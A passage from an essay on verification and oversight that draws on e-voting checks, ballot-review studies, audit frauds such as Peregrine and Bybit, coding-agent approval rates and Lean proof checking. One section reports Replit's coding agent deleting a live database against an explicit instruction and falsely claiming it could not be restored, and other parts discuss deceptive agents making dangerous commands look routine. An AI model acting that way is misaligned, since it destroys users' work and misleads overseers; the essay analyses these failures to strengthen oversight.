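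Some of the best figures come from Estonia, where people can vote on a computer and then check the vote with a phone. The phone has to fetch the stored vote from a server, so officials can count the checks. Officials couldn't count them in a system like Switzerland's, where voters compare a return code with a sheet they received by mail, because the comparison leaves no record.

According to *Estonian Voting Verification Mechanism Revisited* (2016), Estonia added the check after its 2011 election because of security concerns. The design avoids the additional channels that Norway's system used before and after voting. Hilt, Sein and colleagues (2023), in *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol*, describe the procedure:

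1. The voter downloads the voting application to a computer, logs in with a state-issued electronic ID and chooses a candidate.
2. The application encrypts the choice using a random number. The voter signs the encrypted vote with the ID, and it goes to the server.
3. The application displays a QR code that contains the random number and a reference to the stored vote.
4. The voter scans the code with a checking app on a phone.
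5. The phone downloads the encrypted vote and checks the signature. It then finds the candidate whose name, encrypted with the same random number, matches the stored vote.
6. The phone displays that candidate, and the voter decides whether it is the right one.

As in the Benaloh challenge, a computer that submitted a vote for Bob can't supply a random number that would make an honest phone display Alice. Unlike a ballot opened in that challenge, this vote still counts.

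Voters can check their vote up to three times within 30 minutes of casting it. The time limit makes it harder to force someone to prove how they voted. *E-voting in Estonia* (2016) points out that someone applying pressure could stay for the half hour, but the voter can vote again later.

In Estonia's online voting, a voter's phone checks the vote independently, but the computer used to vote supplies the notice and much of the procedure. The last page of the voting application tells voters that they can check their vote, names the app to use and displays the QR code. The official guide from Estonia's election website, valimised.ee (2025), also names the app and tells voters who want to check their vote to install it before voting. This notice comes from outside the voting application, but it helps only voters who read the guide.

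Checking the vote by phone also fails if the voter installs a false app. *E-voting in Estonia* describes an attack in which a false checking app secretly gets the name to display from a false voting application. A compromised computer could direct voters to the false app, since the last page it shows tells them which app to use. If attackers distributed the app widely, though, somebody would probably discover it by comparing it with the real one.

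### How many Estonians check

Checking is optional, and voters checked 5.5% of internet votes in the 2023 parliamentary election. Not knowing about the option explains only part of this, because 68.3% of internet voters in a survey after the election said they knew about it. If only those people checked, and each voted once, about 8% of them checked their vote.

The survey also suggests that people easily miss a notice on a screen. The voting application offers the check to everyone on its last page, yet almost a third of internet voters did not know about it. The true share may be larger, because respondents only had to say whether they knew that checking was possible, and some may have said yes without having known.

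The next year's rate was higher. *I-voting*, published by RIA, the state authority that runs the vote collection server, reports that nearly 10% of internet voters checked their votes in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest rate to date. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since one is a share of votes and the other a share of voters. European elections also tend to attract fewer voters, who may be unusually careful.

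With the other values in the earlier table unchanged, raising the verification rate from 5.5% to 10% would cut the number of altered votes needed for a 95% chance of a valid report from 97 to about 53. In the October 2025 local elections, more than 270,800 people voted online, or 45.6% of all voters, according to RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025). With that many online voters, a 5.5% rate would mean about 14,900 checks and a 10% rate about 27,000.

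Even these rates may overstate how many people verified their votes. The server can record that a phone fetched a vote, but not whether the voter read the candidate's name before the app closed. A log of how often people open the sources cited in an AI system's answer would have the same weakness, because people can open a page without reading it.

Estonia has also built a prototype app for voting by phone. The app would make voting more convenient, but it could make checking harder, because someone who votes on their only phone would have to borrow another device for an independent check.

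### A few seconds for a printed ballot

Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks, who watched 87 people vote on ballot-marking devices in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a primary election in May 2018. Of these voters, 47% did not look at the printed ballot before depositing it. The other 53% looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests.

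That is about a fifth of a second per contest. In the 2022 experiment by Kortum and colleagues, participants had to check every contest and took almost six seconds for each one on a long ballot. At that speed, 18 contests would take more than a minute and a half. Some voters in Gatlinburg may have used their few seconds to check the one contest they cared about most, but this would not protect the other 17.

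The same researchers questioned voters outside a polling place near Chattanooga. They showed each voter an unmarked sample ballot and asked whether it was the one they had just voted on. When one contest listed entirely different candidates, 56% wrongly said yes. When the ballot was correct, 14% wrongly said no.

Princeton CITP concludes from the two results that voters neither try to verify their ballots nor can do so effectively. The observations in Gatlinburg are good evidence that voters often don't check, but the second claim goes too far because the memory test provides little evidence about whether they could. A reader commenting on the article objected that the researchers did not record how long people looked at the sample or how much time had passed since they voted. The reader added that one of the changed contests had only one candidate, so voters had little reason to remember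 it, and also blamed the real ballot's design, since text printed entirely in capitals is hard to read.

### People who checked the screen instead

The mock election by Chapman and colleagues gives one possible reason people don't check the printed ballot. All three voting machines displayed a review screen before printing, and observers recorded how carefully people checked the screen and the paper.

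| Machine | Checked the screen at least partly | Checked the paper carefully | Checked the paper partly | Did not check the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 13 of 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 8 of 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 24 of 34 | 11 | 10 | 13 |

Everyone who used machine A checked the paper at least partly, while more than half of the people who used the other two machines did not check it at all. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.005$ in Fisher's exact test on these counts). People may have felt they had already checked their votes on the screen and did not need to check again.

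But there are other explanations. Machine A had an unreliable touchscreen, which may have made people suspicious. It also printed a ballot that looked like a hand-marked one, and the researchers tested it in a city where most people were used to marking ballots by hand. Chapman and colleagues avoid drawing statistical conclusions from such a small study.

If the first explanation is right, a clear and convenient display from the system being checked could discourage people from checking anything else. A reviewer who has carefully read an agent's well-organized summary might feel the review is finished.

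People also skipped the check when no machine was involved. Each participant filled in another ballot by hand, and 18 of 34 did not check it afterwards. One person explained, "I filled it out, so that's verification." Eleven made a mistake on this ballot, and only one fixed it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents often require decisions from people, so decision rates are easy to measure. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

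A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are probably safe. Suppose an agent asks for permission to run 1,000 commands, five of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those five and approve 99.5% of the commands. A careless reviewer who rejected 30 at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would stop only 0.15 dangerous commands on average.

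Anthropic's tests suggest that dangerous commands are rare. On 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, the finished version of its automatic classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The company could collect only 52 real examples of an agent going beyond what the user wanted, which it said are hard to capture. The planted-command test is better evidence of carelessness, because testers approved 86% of the planted commands even though all were dangerous.

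The approval rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because the agents improved or because different people were using them, so the rise doesn't show that people became more careless either. The rate also leaves out people who have turned the prompts off, and those who approve almost everything have the most to gain from doing so.

Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. An agent with that permission can write a Python program to do nearly anything.

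(It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. In the first case, almost half of all users had given the agent very broad permission, and in the second, about a quarter had.)

At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. The approval rate leaves out commands that ran without a prompt, so the share of all commands that a person reviewed must be lower than the share of prompts that a person read.

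### Why people may examine plans more closely

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan describes what the agent will do in terms users can compare with what they wanted. To judge a shell command, users often need technical knowledge and an understanding of why the agent would run it.

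But rejecting a plan may just be a normal way of discussing it. A user might reject a good plan because they have thought of another feature, whereas a command that lists the files in a folder leaves little to discuss. The figures also don't show how many bad plans people accepted. Rejecting the plan for the refund function would have helped only if the reviewer had noticed that it counted the 30 days from purchase.

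### What voters think the check is for

People are less likely to check if they misunderstand what a check can reveal. Hilt and colleagues interviewed 13 Estonians who had voted online at least once since it became possible to check a vote by phone. Only two had tried checking, and one failed because they scanned the QR code with the wrong app.

Everyone watched a five-minute video of a person voting and then checking the vote on a phone. The interviewer then asked what the check was for. Seven people said it confirmed that the vote had reached the server. Others mentioned mistakes by the voter, such as clicking on the wrong candidate, or problems with the internet connection. Two mentioned tampering but not where it might happen. Nobody said that the voter's own computer might have changed the vote, which is the main reason the check exists.

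People did better when they could choose from a list of answers. Twelve of the 13 picked the right one, but four of them also wrongly thought the check proved that officials had counted the vote correctly, and another was unsure about some of the other options.

These misunderstandings could explain why so few people check. A voter who thinks the check is for catching their own mistakes has little reason to use it after choosing carefully. Seven of the 13 did not think it was crucial for voters to verify, and two of the 13 said Estonia's online government services were secure enough without it. One called the check a waste of electricity and people's time.

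Misunderstandings could also stop people from reporting an attack. The interviewer asked participants what they would think if the phone displayed a different candidate from the one they had chosen. Eight suspected a technical error, and only two suspected that someone had tampered with the system. Eight also doubted that they had voted correctly. A voter who blames their own mistake or a technical fault might vote again and tell nobody.

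After the interviewer explained the real purpose, 12 of the 13 preferred a voting system with the check and the other had no preference, though this doesn't mean they would use it in the next election. All 13 were volunteers, so the results can't show how common these beliefs are among Estonian voters. But misunderstandings are likely to be at least as common among people who didn't volunteer for an interview about voting and hadn't just watched a video about it.

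Hilt and colleagues recommend campaigns to explain the check, though they warn that a careless campaign could cause distrust. Such campaigns might help, since in the earlier study of messaging apps, far more people compared their keys after the researchers explained why it mattered.

### Saying and doing

People who care about a risk do not necessarily protect themselves from it. *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review* (Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of people who said they were worried about privacy on Facebook but still exposed their information. Whether people used the privacy controls depended mainly on whether they knew how to protect themselves, and how much they cared about privacy made almost no difference.

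The reviewers argue that voters likewise need to know why and how to verify a ballot, and that the check must be easy enough to complete. The Estonian figures fit this argument. Most internet voters knew they could check their vote but few did, and knowing that a check exists doesn't mean knowing what it is for or having the right app on the phone.

People also overstate how much they check. In the experiments with the Benaloh challenge and with the disguised memory test, most people whose check had failed later said they had verified.

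There may be a similar gap between what people say and what they do with AI-written code. Most practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they were stricter with it, but the labeling experiment in the same paper showed no clear sign of this. The experiment involved different people, though, so some of the surveyed practitioners may be as strict as they say.

The people who check may have particular traits. Quesenbery and colleagues describe a 2007 dissertation by Everett on who noticed changes to a ballot. The only personality trait that predicted noticing was openness to experience, which includes curiosity and imagination. People who followed news about election security were also more likely to notice. An attacker who could guess who these people were could more easily avoid them.

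### When skipping a check makes sense

Some people skip a check because it isn't worth their time, and they may be right. Let $p$ be the chance that the work is wrong, $d$ the chance that a person who checks notices the error, $L$ the loss that this person would then avoid, and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile for that person if

$$pdL > c.$$

Suppose a reviewer can check a function by recalculating a refund it affects, which takes five minutes and always reveals any error. Suppose also that one function in 50 contains an error. If an error would later take the reviewer an hour to repair, the five-minute check saves an average of 1.2 minutes of repairs. But if the error would deny 100 customers £80 each, the check saves them an average of £160 in total. The reviewer can therefore save time by skipping a check that is well worth making for the customers.

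The difference is even larger in an election. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 of 270,800 internet votes. Any one voter has less than a 0.4% chance of being affected, and restoring a single vote will almost never change the result, so even a two-minute check may not seem worthwhile. But if 5.5% of voters check, and they notice and report problems at the rates used earlier, officials will receive about 30 valid reports, compared with none if every voter decides not to check.

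The interviewees who said that not everyone needs to verify were partly right, but voters who do not check can reasonably trust the system only while enough others keep checking.

This reasoning doesn't explain all the skipped checks. Some people could not have properly weighed the effort of checking against the benefits, because they did not understand the check. The Estonian interviewees did not know what it was for, and some voters in the mock election thought the printed ballot was a receipt.

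Approval prompts make it harder to calculate whether checking is worthwhile. Anthropic says that developers who get these prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts take about 33 minutes a day. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user has to read prompts for nearly three hours to find one. That much time is worth spending to stop a command that would delete a customer database, but not one that would delete a temporary file.

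A sensible user would save their attention for commands that could do serious damage, but they have to read a command to know whether it could. If they rely on the agent's description to decide which commands to read closely, a mistaken or deceptive agent can make a dangerous one seem routine.

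## Cases in which the checked party controlled the check

A broker in Iowa misled his auditors for almost 20 years by choosing the address for the letters they meant to send to his bank.

### Peregrine's post office box

Russell Wasendorf owned and ran Peregrine Financial Group, which held money for futures traders. The law required Peregrine to keep that money in separate accounts, and the company reported having more than $200 million of it at U.S. Bank. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued the bank. According to its *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), the average balance since 2005 was about $15.7 million. Wasendorf had taken more than $215 million.

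Auditors normally test such a claim with a bank confirmation. They write to the bank to ask what is in the account, and the bank replies directly, so they don't have to rely on the client's records. Peregrine's outside auditor and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, both did this. Wasendorf rented a post office box in Cedar Falls to intercept their letters.

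The CFTC barred Peregrine's outside auditor from practicing before it, finding that she had let the firm's accounting staff prepare the bank confirmation request and identify who should receive it (CFTC, 2013). The staff gave her the form and an envelope, which she mailed to Wasendorf's box. He returned the form with a bank employee's forged signature. Mailing the form herself did not prevent the fraud, because Peregrine had supplied the address.

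NFA made much the same mistake. Its president told a Senate committee that NFA had taken the address from a letter that appeared to come from the bank (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). He said the post office box did not look suspicious because banks often use one for confirmation requests.

Wasendorf also controlled the other ways to check the balance. The bank's statements came straight to him, and within hours he gave his accounting department counterfeits. "No one else ever saw an actual U.S. Bank statement," he wrote in a confession quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* (2012). He forged online statements too. The CFTC alleged that the bank's computer system contained a note that, at Wasendorf's request, nobody was authorized to confirm the balance.

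### The year the bank's answer got through

In May 2011, one of NFA's forms did reach a real bank employee. She filled in the true balance, $7.1 million, and returned the form to NFA. According to the CFTC complaint, she also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent that version to NFA as well.

NFA now had two conflicting answers about the same account. It later hired Berkeley Research Group to review what went wrong. Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a brokerage's blog post that is highly critical of NFA, summarizes the findings. The staff auditor accepted the "corrected" form without question, assuming a supervisor would deal with it, but the supervisor had not compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents. Calling the bank on a phone number not taken from Peregrine's paperwork would probably have settled the matter.

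The review suggests that nobody called because of inexperience and workplace culture. Of the 23 NFA employees who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012, 18 were fresh out of college, and auditors said the workplace did not encourage junior staff to ask questions. An independent observation had reached the NFA, but the people who received it did not treat the mismatch as a warning.

### How the fraud ended

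NFA began another examination in June 2012 and told Peregrine that it was switching to electronic confirmations. Peregrine had to authorize this, and Wasendorf did so on July 8. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving a signed confession.

NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and have the manager join a conference call. The manager said the balance was about $5 million. Three days earlier, Peregrine had reported holding about $380 million for customers, just over half of it at U.S. Bank. A court later sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

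NFA's chairman credited its auditors with uncovering the fraud. Attain Alternatives replied that the change of method was not NFA's idea, since the review traced it to a letter from Bank of America refusing to accept any more paper confirmations. Under either account, the fraud may have lasted as long as it did because the checks kept using a channel that Wasendorf controlled.

Regulators then tried to get the balances directly from the banks. NFA proposed a rule that would give it online, view-only access to customer accounts so it could compare the banks' figures with the brokers' daily reports. In 2013 the CFTC required brokers to use only banks that would give the CFTC itself read-only access. It later extended the deadline because banks wanted it to sign access agreements first (CFTC, 2014).

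The CFTC has since dropped that requirement, effective February 21, 2025 (CFTC, 2025). CFTC's *Fact Sheet and Q&A* (2024) cites practical difficulties and the cybersecurity risk of maintaining so much access. The agency now relies mainly on an automated system, developed by NFA and the exchange operator CME, that confirms balances daily. Banks must still agree to answer regulators' questions promptly and directly. Somebody therefore has to maintain an independent route to the facts and keep it secure.

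### The auditors' rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, addresses this problem explicitly in *AS 2310*. The current version, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, requires auditors to control the confirmation process so that nobody is likely to intercept or alter their communications with the bank. The standard does not govern NFA examinations, but it covers most of what went wrong in them.

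| What happened at Peregrine | What the current standard tells auditors to do |
| --- | --- |
| The firm's staff prepared the request and chose the recipient | Select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the responses themselves |
| The request went to an address that Wasendorf had supplied | Determine that requests are properly addressed |
| A second form contradicted the bank's answer | Consider any sign that someone intercepted or altered a response |
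| Auditors relied on a reply by post | Confirm the balance, or get it by directly accessing the bank's information |

The standard lists several warning signs, including a reply from an unexpected address and a reply without a signature. If the bank sends its answer to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it directly. Auditors may use an electronic service to carry the messages, but not if the company being audited could override the service's controls.

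A request can state a balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. According to the standard, the blank form may give more reliable evidence, although fewer recipients may reply. The refund reviewer could similarly ask the finance department when the 30 days start, rather than whether they start at purchase.

The other provision concerns requests that recipients answer only if they disagree. Auditors generally can't rely on these alone, because silence may mean that the figure is right or that nobody read the letter. A company that takes a lack of complaints as proof that its AI agent works well is relying on the same kind of evidence.

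The earlier version of AS 2310 already required auditors to control confirmations, but they repeatedly failed to do so, which Federal Register (2023) gives as one reason for replacing it. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations* reports that the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, has also updated its own standard to reflect the wider use of electronic intermediaries. The updated standard applies to periods ending on or after December 15, 2028.

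### iVote's telephone line

Voters cast about 280,000 votes through iVote, an internet voting system, in the March 2015 election in the Australian state of New South Wales. *Overview of the iVote 2015 voting system*, by Brightwell and Cucurull, explains that voters could check their votes by calling from any phone and entering their details, and a separate verification server then read the vote aloud.

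Voters could check their votes by telephone, and a hacked computer can't alter what a voter hears on the phone, but they got the number from the voting website. J. Alex Halderman and Vanessa Teague, security researchers who examined the live system during the election, found that an attacker who controlled the page could display a different number. An automated line at that number could then read back the vote the person had meant to cast.

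Halderman and Teague also found that such an attack was possible because the voting page loaded code from an outside server with weak security. They reported this to the authorities, who removed the code, but people had already been voting for several days. Nobody has shown that an attacker changed any votes.

Ian Brightwell of the state's electoral commission replied that the commission's advice was that interception was about as likely as a malicious postman replacing a postal vote. Computerworld's *NSW Electoral Commission defends iVote system* quotes him as saying that the verification service would detect any large attack. He also complained that the researchers had not disclosed their links to Verified Voting, a US group that he described as lobbying against internet voting.

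His argument about detection is sound if voters reach the real service. The commission said that 1.7% of iVote voters used the service. If those voters noticed and reported every altered vote, an attacker who altered 175 votes at random would have about a 95% chance of being exposed. But if the attacker also replaced the service's number, the service would protect only voters who got the real number elsewhere. The comparison with a postman also leaves out scale, since a postman has to replace envelopes one by one, while altered code can change votes automatically.

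The commission also said that no voter who used the service had identified an anomaly. Computerworld's *NSW's eVoting system under fire* reports Teague's objection that the important figure was how many people had tried to verify their votes and failed, which the commission still had not published more than a year later. A voter might have failed to retrieve a vote because they mistyped a number, or because the system lost or changed the vote. Leaving out the failed calls could make the service appear to have found no problems when it had. Teague, Culnane and colleagues (2017) later told an inquiry that officials' public remarks about the failure rate had been inconsistent.

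That inquiry followed a recommendation from a parliamentary committee, according to the NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on security of the iVote system*. The commission then prepared a new version of iVote for the 2019 election, and its *iVote refresh* describes the changes it made in response to the committee and the inquiry. The state stopped using iVote after a different failure in December 2021, when the system could not cope with demand and some people could not vote in local elections.

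### Several signers and one display at Bybit

The Wasendorf case and the iVote weakness both involved directing a check to a false address. At Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, attackers instead falsified what people saw when they checked.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed a transaction. The signers used a web interface from the company Safe. On February 21, 2025, they approved what the interface displayed as a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave control of the wallet to attackers, who took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

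The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the code that Safe's website sent to Bybit. The signers also had to approve the transaction on hardware devices, which could have let them check it independently, but the devices did not show it in a form that people could easily understand. The next section discusses readable signing displays, among other remedies.

Bybit learned of the theft when the money left. Investigators reconstructed what happened partly from copies of the altered code in the signers' browsers and in a public web archive. The attackers had removed the code from Safe's website within minutes of the theft, so anyone who inspected the site later would have found nothing wrong. Safe later said it had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. Bybit borrowed funds to cover the loss and kept withdrawals open.

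Requiring several signatures protects well against one dishonest signer or one stolen key. It protects much less against a false display that all the signers use. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying any one display, and that signers always refuse a transaction that looks wrong to them:

| Arrangement | Chance that everyone approves the false transaction |
| --- | --- |
| One signer | 10% |
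| Three signers, one shared display | 10% |
| Thirty signers, one shared display | 10% |
| Three signers, two sharing a display and one with an independent display | 1% |
| Three signers, three independent displays | 0.1% |

If each of $k$ independent displays has a chance $s$ of being falsified, the chance that all of them are falsified is $s^k$, where $k$ is the number of displays, not people. Three laptops that load the same page from the same company count as one display because they aren't independent.

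Signers sometimes miss things even when the display is accurate, so a second person who looks at the same screen may catch an ordinary mistake. But that person can't catch a manipulation that the screen conceals. A company has the same problem if three managers approve a coding agent's change after reading the agent's summary. Having one of them run their own test would probably help more than adding a fourth manager.

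### A recovery that was supposed to be impossible

In a case involving Replit's coding agent, the false information came from the AI system itself. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

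Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. By his account, the agent told him that the platform's rollback feature could not restore the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

The agent had controlled Lemkin's view of whether the database could be recovered. A false report that recovery is impossible is particularly harmful because a person who believes it has no reason to attempt the recovery that would disprove it. Testing the claim took Lemkin little effort, but he could have lost the database if he had believed it. If the agent had instead falsely reported that the data was safe, he would have discovered the error the next time he looked for a record.

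Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, and that the agent had not had access to the right internal documentation. The company started automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working in development could not delete a live database. It also said it would make the agent search Replit's documentation and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change any code.

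If Masad's explanation is right, the agent didn't know that a rollback would work, so its answer would have been careless and false but not deliberately deceptive. Lemkin also reported that the agent had made up data and misreported test results, which is more worrying. But most of the public evidence is his posts and screenshots, which show what the agent told him more clearly than why it said it.

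The documentation would have helped only if the agent had read it and reported it correctly. Users could more safely learn about backups from a page Replit controls, and practice restoring a project before they need to.

### When an AI answer supplies the phone number

The shop's reviewer could avoid the agent's influence by phoning the finance department, as long as the agent hadn't supplied the phone number. Many people now ask an AI system for such numbers.

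In August 2025, The Washington Post reported on a man who had searched Google for a cruise line's customer-service number. Google's AI-written answer gave him the number of a scammer, who posed as the company and took his card details. He discovered the fraud from charges on his card, a record that neither the AI system nor the scammer controlled. The newspaper found that ChatGPT had also given the scammer's number.

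Google said its AI results usually directed people to official information for common searches, and that it had acted on examples the newspaper sent. That may be true, but results that are only usually official give little protection to someone about to read out a card number.

Scammers can do this without access to the AI system by posting a false number beside a company's name on websites that the system is likely to read. The system then repeats the number. Scammers have long planted false numbers in ordinary search results, where people can see which website each number comes from. An AI answer, however, may present the number alone, as though it were the company's.

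This case differs from Peregrine's because an outsider chose the false channel that the AI system supplied, but the effect on the caller was much the same. The voting experiment in which complaints went to the attacker tested a similar failure, and many participants believed the false reply. A person on the phone can be even more convincing because they can answer questions and adapt their story.

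People can avoid the problem by taking the number from the back of a bank card, a past bill or a website whose address they already know. Asking the same AI system whether the number is genuine would not help much if the system drew on the same false pages.

### From cases to rates

These cases prove that each kind of failure can happen, and the best-documented ones show how. Peregrine is especially informative because a confession, bank records and a review of more than 190,000 documents all describe the same fraud. There is less evidence for the other cases, and some of the details come from organizations defending their own conduct.

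None of these cases shows how often such failures occur. Nobody knows how many AI answers contained correct phone numbers during the weeks when the cruise line's number was wrong, or how often Replit's agent gave accurate advice about recovery. Failures that cost $1.5 billion or involve a well-known investor are also much more likely to become public. Deceptions that nobody has discovered are missing entirely, as Peregrine's would have been for nearly 20 years.

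Successful checks also receive less attention than failed ones. Roth testified that NFA takes emergency action against 8 to 10 firms a year, mostly after detecting some form of fraud, and that its staff had identified forged bank documents in several other cases. Auditors can therefore detect some forgeries, but nobody can calculate their detection rate without knowing how many they missed.

To measure a failure rate, researchers need cases that were not selected because they failed. After Peregrine collapsed, NFA and CME agreed to confirm the customer accounts of all the brokers they oversaw at the same time, which could show how many others had false balances. Researchers could similarly ask an AI system for the phone numbers of 1,000 companies, in the words real customers use, and compare the answers with the companies' own records. If they found no false numbers, the true error rate for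 such questions would probably be below 0.3%.

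## Designs that keep the checked system out of the check

Wasendorf supplied the address for his auditors' letters, and Bybit's signers all read the same company's web page. In both cases, getting one part of the check from somewhere else could have exposed the fraud. People who oversee AI systems can also get each of the five parts from somewhere else, although some are much harder to replace than others. The reference is often the hardest, and mathematicians who write computer-checked proofs have learned a lot about it.

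### Instructions written in advance

Before an agent starts on a type of work, a company can decide how people will check it. It can keep the checking instructions where the agent can't edit them, send them to reviewers separately, and state that the instructions override anything on the screen. Similar measures helped in the voting experiments, but many voters still failed to notice a missing code.

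The check should also come last, so that nothing after it distracts from a missing result, although the voting experiments offer only weak evidence that this helps. A harness that withholds the work until it has a result gives stronger protection, because it works even if nobody notices that the check is missing.

Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, has public instructions of this kind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists four checks, each stricter than the one before:

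| Check | Added protection |
| --- | --- |
| Look for blue double check marks beside the theorem | Catches an unfinished proof of that theorem |
| List the axioms the proof relies on | Catches unfinished proofs and unproved assumptions in earlier results |
| Replay the stored proofs with a separate tool | Catches some software bugs and theorems added without a check |
| Compare the proof with a trusted statement file | Catches proofs written to deceive |

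The manual recommends the last check for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, so readers don't have to rely on an AI system to tell them how suspicious to be.

Somebody has to keep such instructions up to date. For example, in version 4.35.0 Lean removed one of the warning signs described in its manual, so a person with an old copy of the manual might look for a warning that can no longer appear.

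### Which statement did the computer check?

Lean's kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. It can establish that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what somebody meant to prove. Pollack (1997) separated these two questions in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?", but only a person can answer "What theorem is it?", because that means comparing a formal statement with an idea expressed in ordinary language.

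Answering the question about meaning takes much less reading. The person needs to read the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any assumptions, but not the proof.

This made a big difference when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. Yet *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean community declared both the statement and the proof correct the next day.

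*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Reviewers could therefore compare the statement in the new proof with one that people had written before the proof existed.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A small change in translating a statement into Lean can produce a valid proof of a different statement. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI system translating "3/2 = 1.5". If the translation doesn't specify the type of number, Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder. The statement then becomes 3/2 = 1, and Lean accepts a proof of it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that changes "odd" to "prime" in a sentence. Lean could not detect that the user had meant "odd".

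A refund agent could likewise give the shop a flawless proof that its function refunds everything returned within 30 days of purchase.

Such errors are common even in the problem sets that researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five of these sets and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. These figures don't give an error rate, because the variants overlap and many warnings may be false alarms. One exercise applied only to finite-dimensional spaces, but the formal version left that condition out. Another had contradictory conditions, from which a prover can derive anything.

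Sometimes an AI system writes both the formal statement and the proof, just as the refund agent wrote both the expected refunds and the function. *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) describes how AxiomProver, an AI system for proving theorems, received three theorems in a plain-language file and produced one file with the formal statements and another with the proofs. But the mathematicians had written the original theorems, so they had an independent reference to compare with the formal statements.

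Writing a reliable reference can be slow, even for experts. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand. They reviewed each one themselves, then had AI models audit them, which revealed mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, the audits showed that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

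### When the display misleads the reader

People also need an accurate display to know which statement a computer has checked. Proof checkers store formulas in an internal form and print them as text. Freek Wiedijk called a fault in this printing Pollack-inconsistency. Kubota explains on a mailing list that a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. If it can't, a person may read a different statement from the one the system checked.

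*Stateless HOL* (2011) gives a simple example from a modified version of the proof checker HOL Light:

1. The user defines X as 0, and the system stores the theorem X = 0.
2. The user deletes the definition and defines X as 1, which gives the theorem X = 1.
3. The user asks to see both theorems, and the system prints "X = 0" and "X = 1".

The kernel is still sound. It treats the old X and the new X as different objects, so nobody can combine the theorems to prove that 0 = 1. But the reader sees an apparent contradiction, and someone who saw only the old theorem would think it was about the new X. The system could remedy this by printing "obsolete theorem" whenever a definition has changed.

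A system can read its printed formulas back correctly and still mislead the people who read them. In the same mailing-list discussion, Mark Adams, who developed a proof checker designed to avoid these problems, pointed out that a system would pass this test if it printed "true" as "false" and read "false" back as "true".

An approval prompt can have a similar fault. If the harness cuts off a long command to fit the window, the user approves text that differs from what the computer will run, even if the agent acted honestly.

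### Matching a proof with a trusted statement

A Lean tool called comparator lets an overseer fix the statement before seeing anyone's proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it works roughly like this:

1. The overseer writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and a gap where the proof should go.
2. The prover, which may be an AI system, submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
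3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what their code can do.
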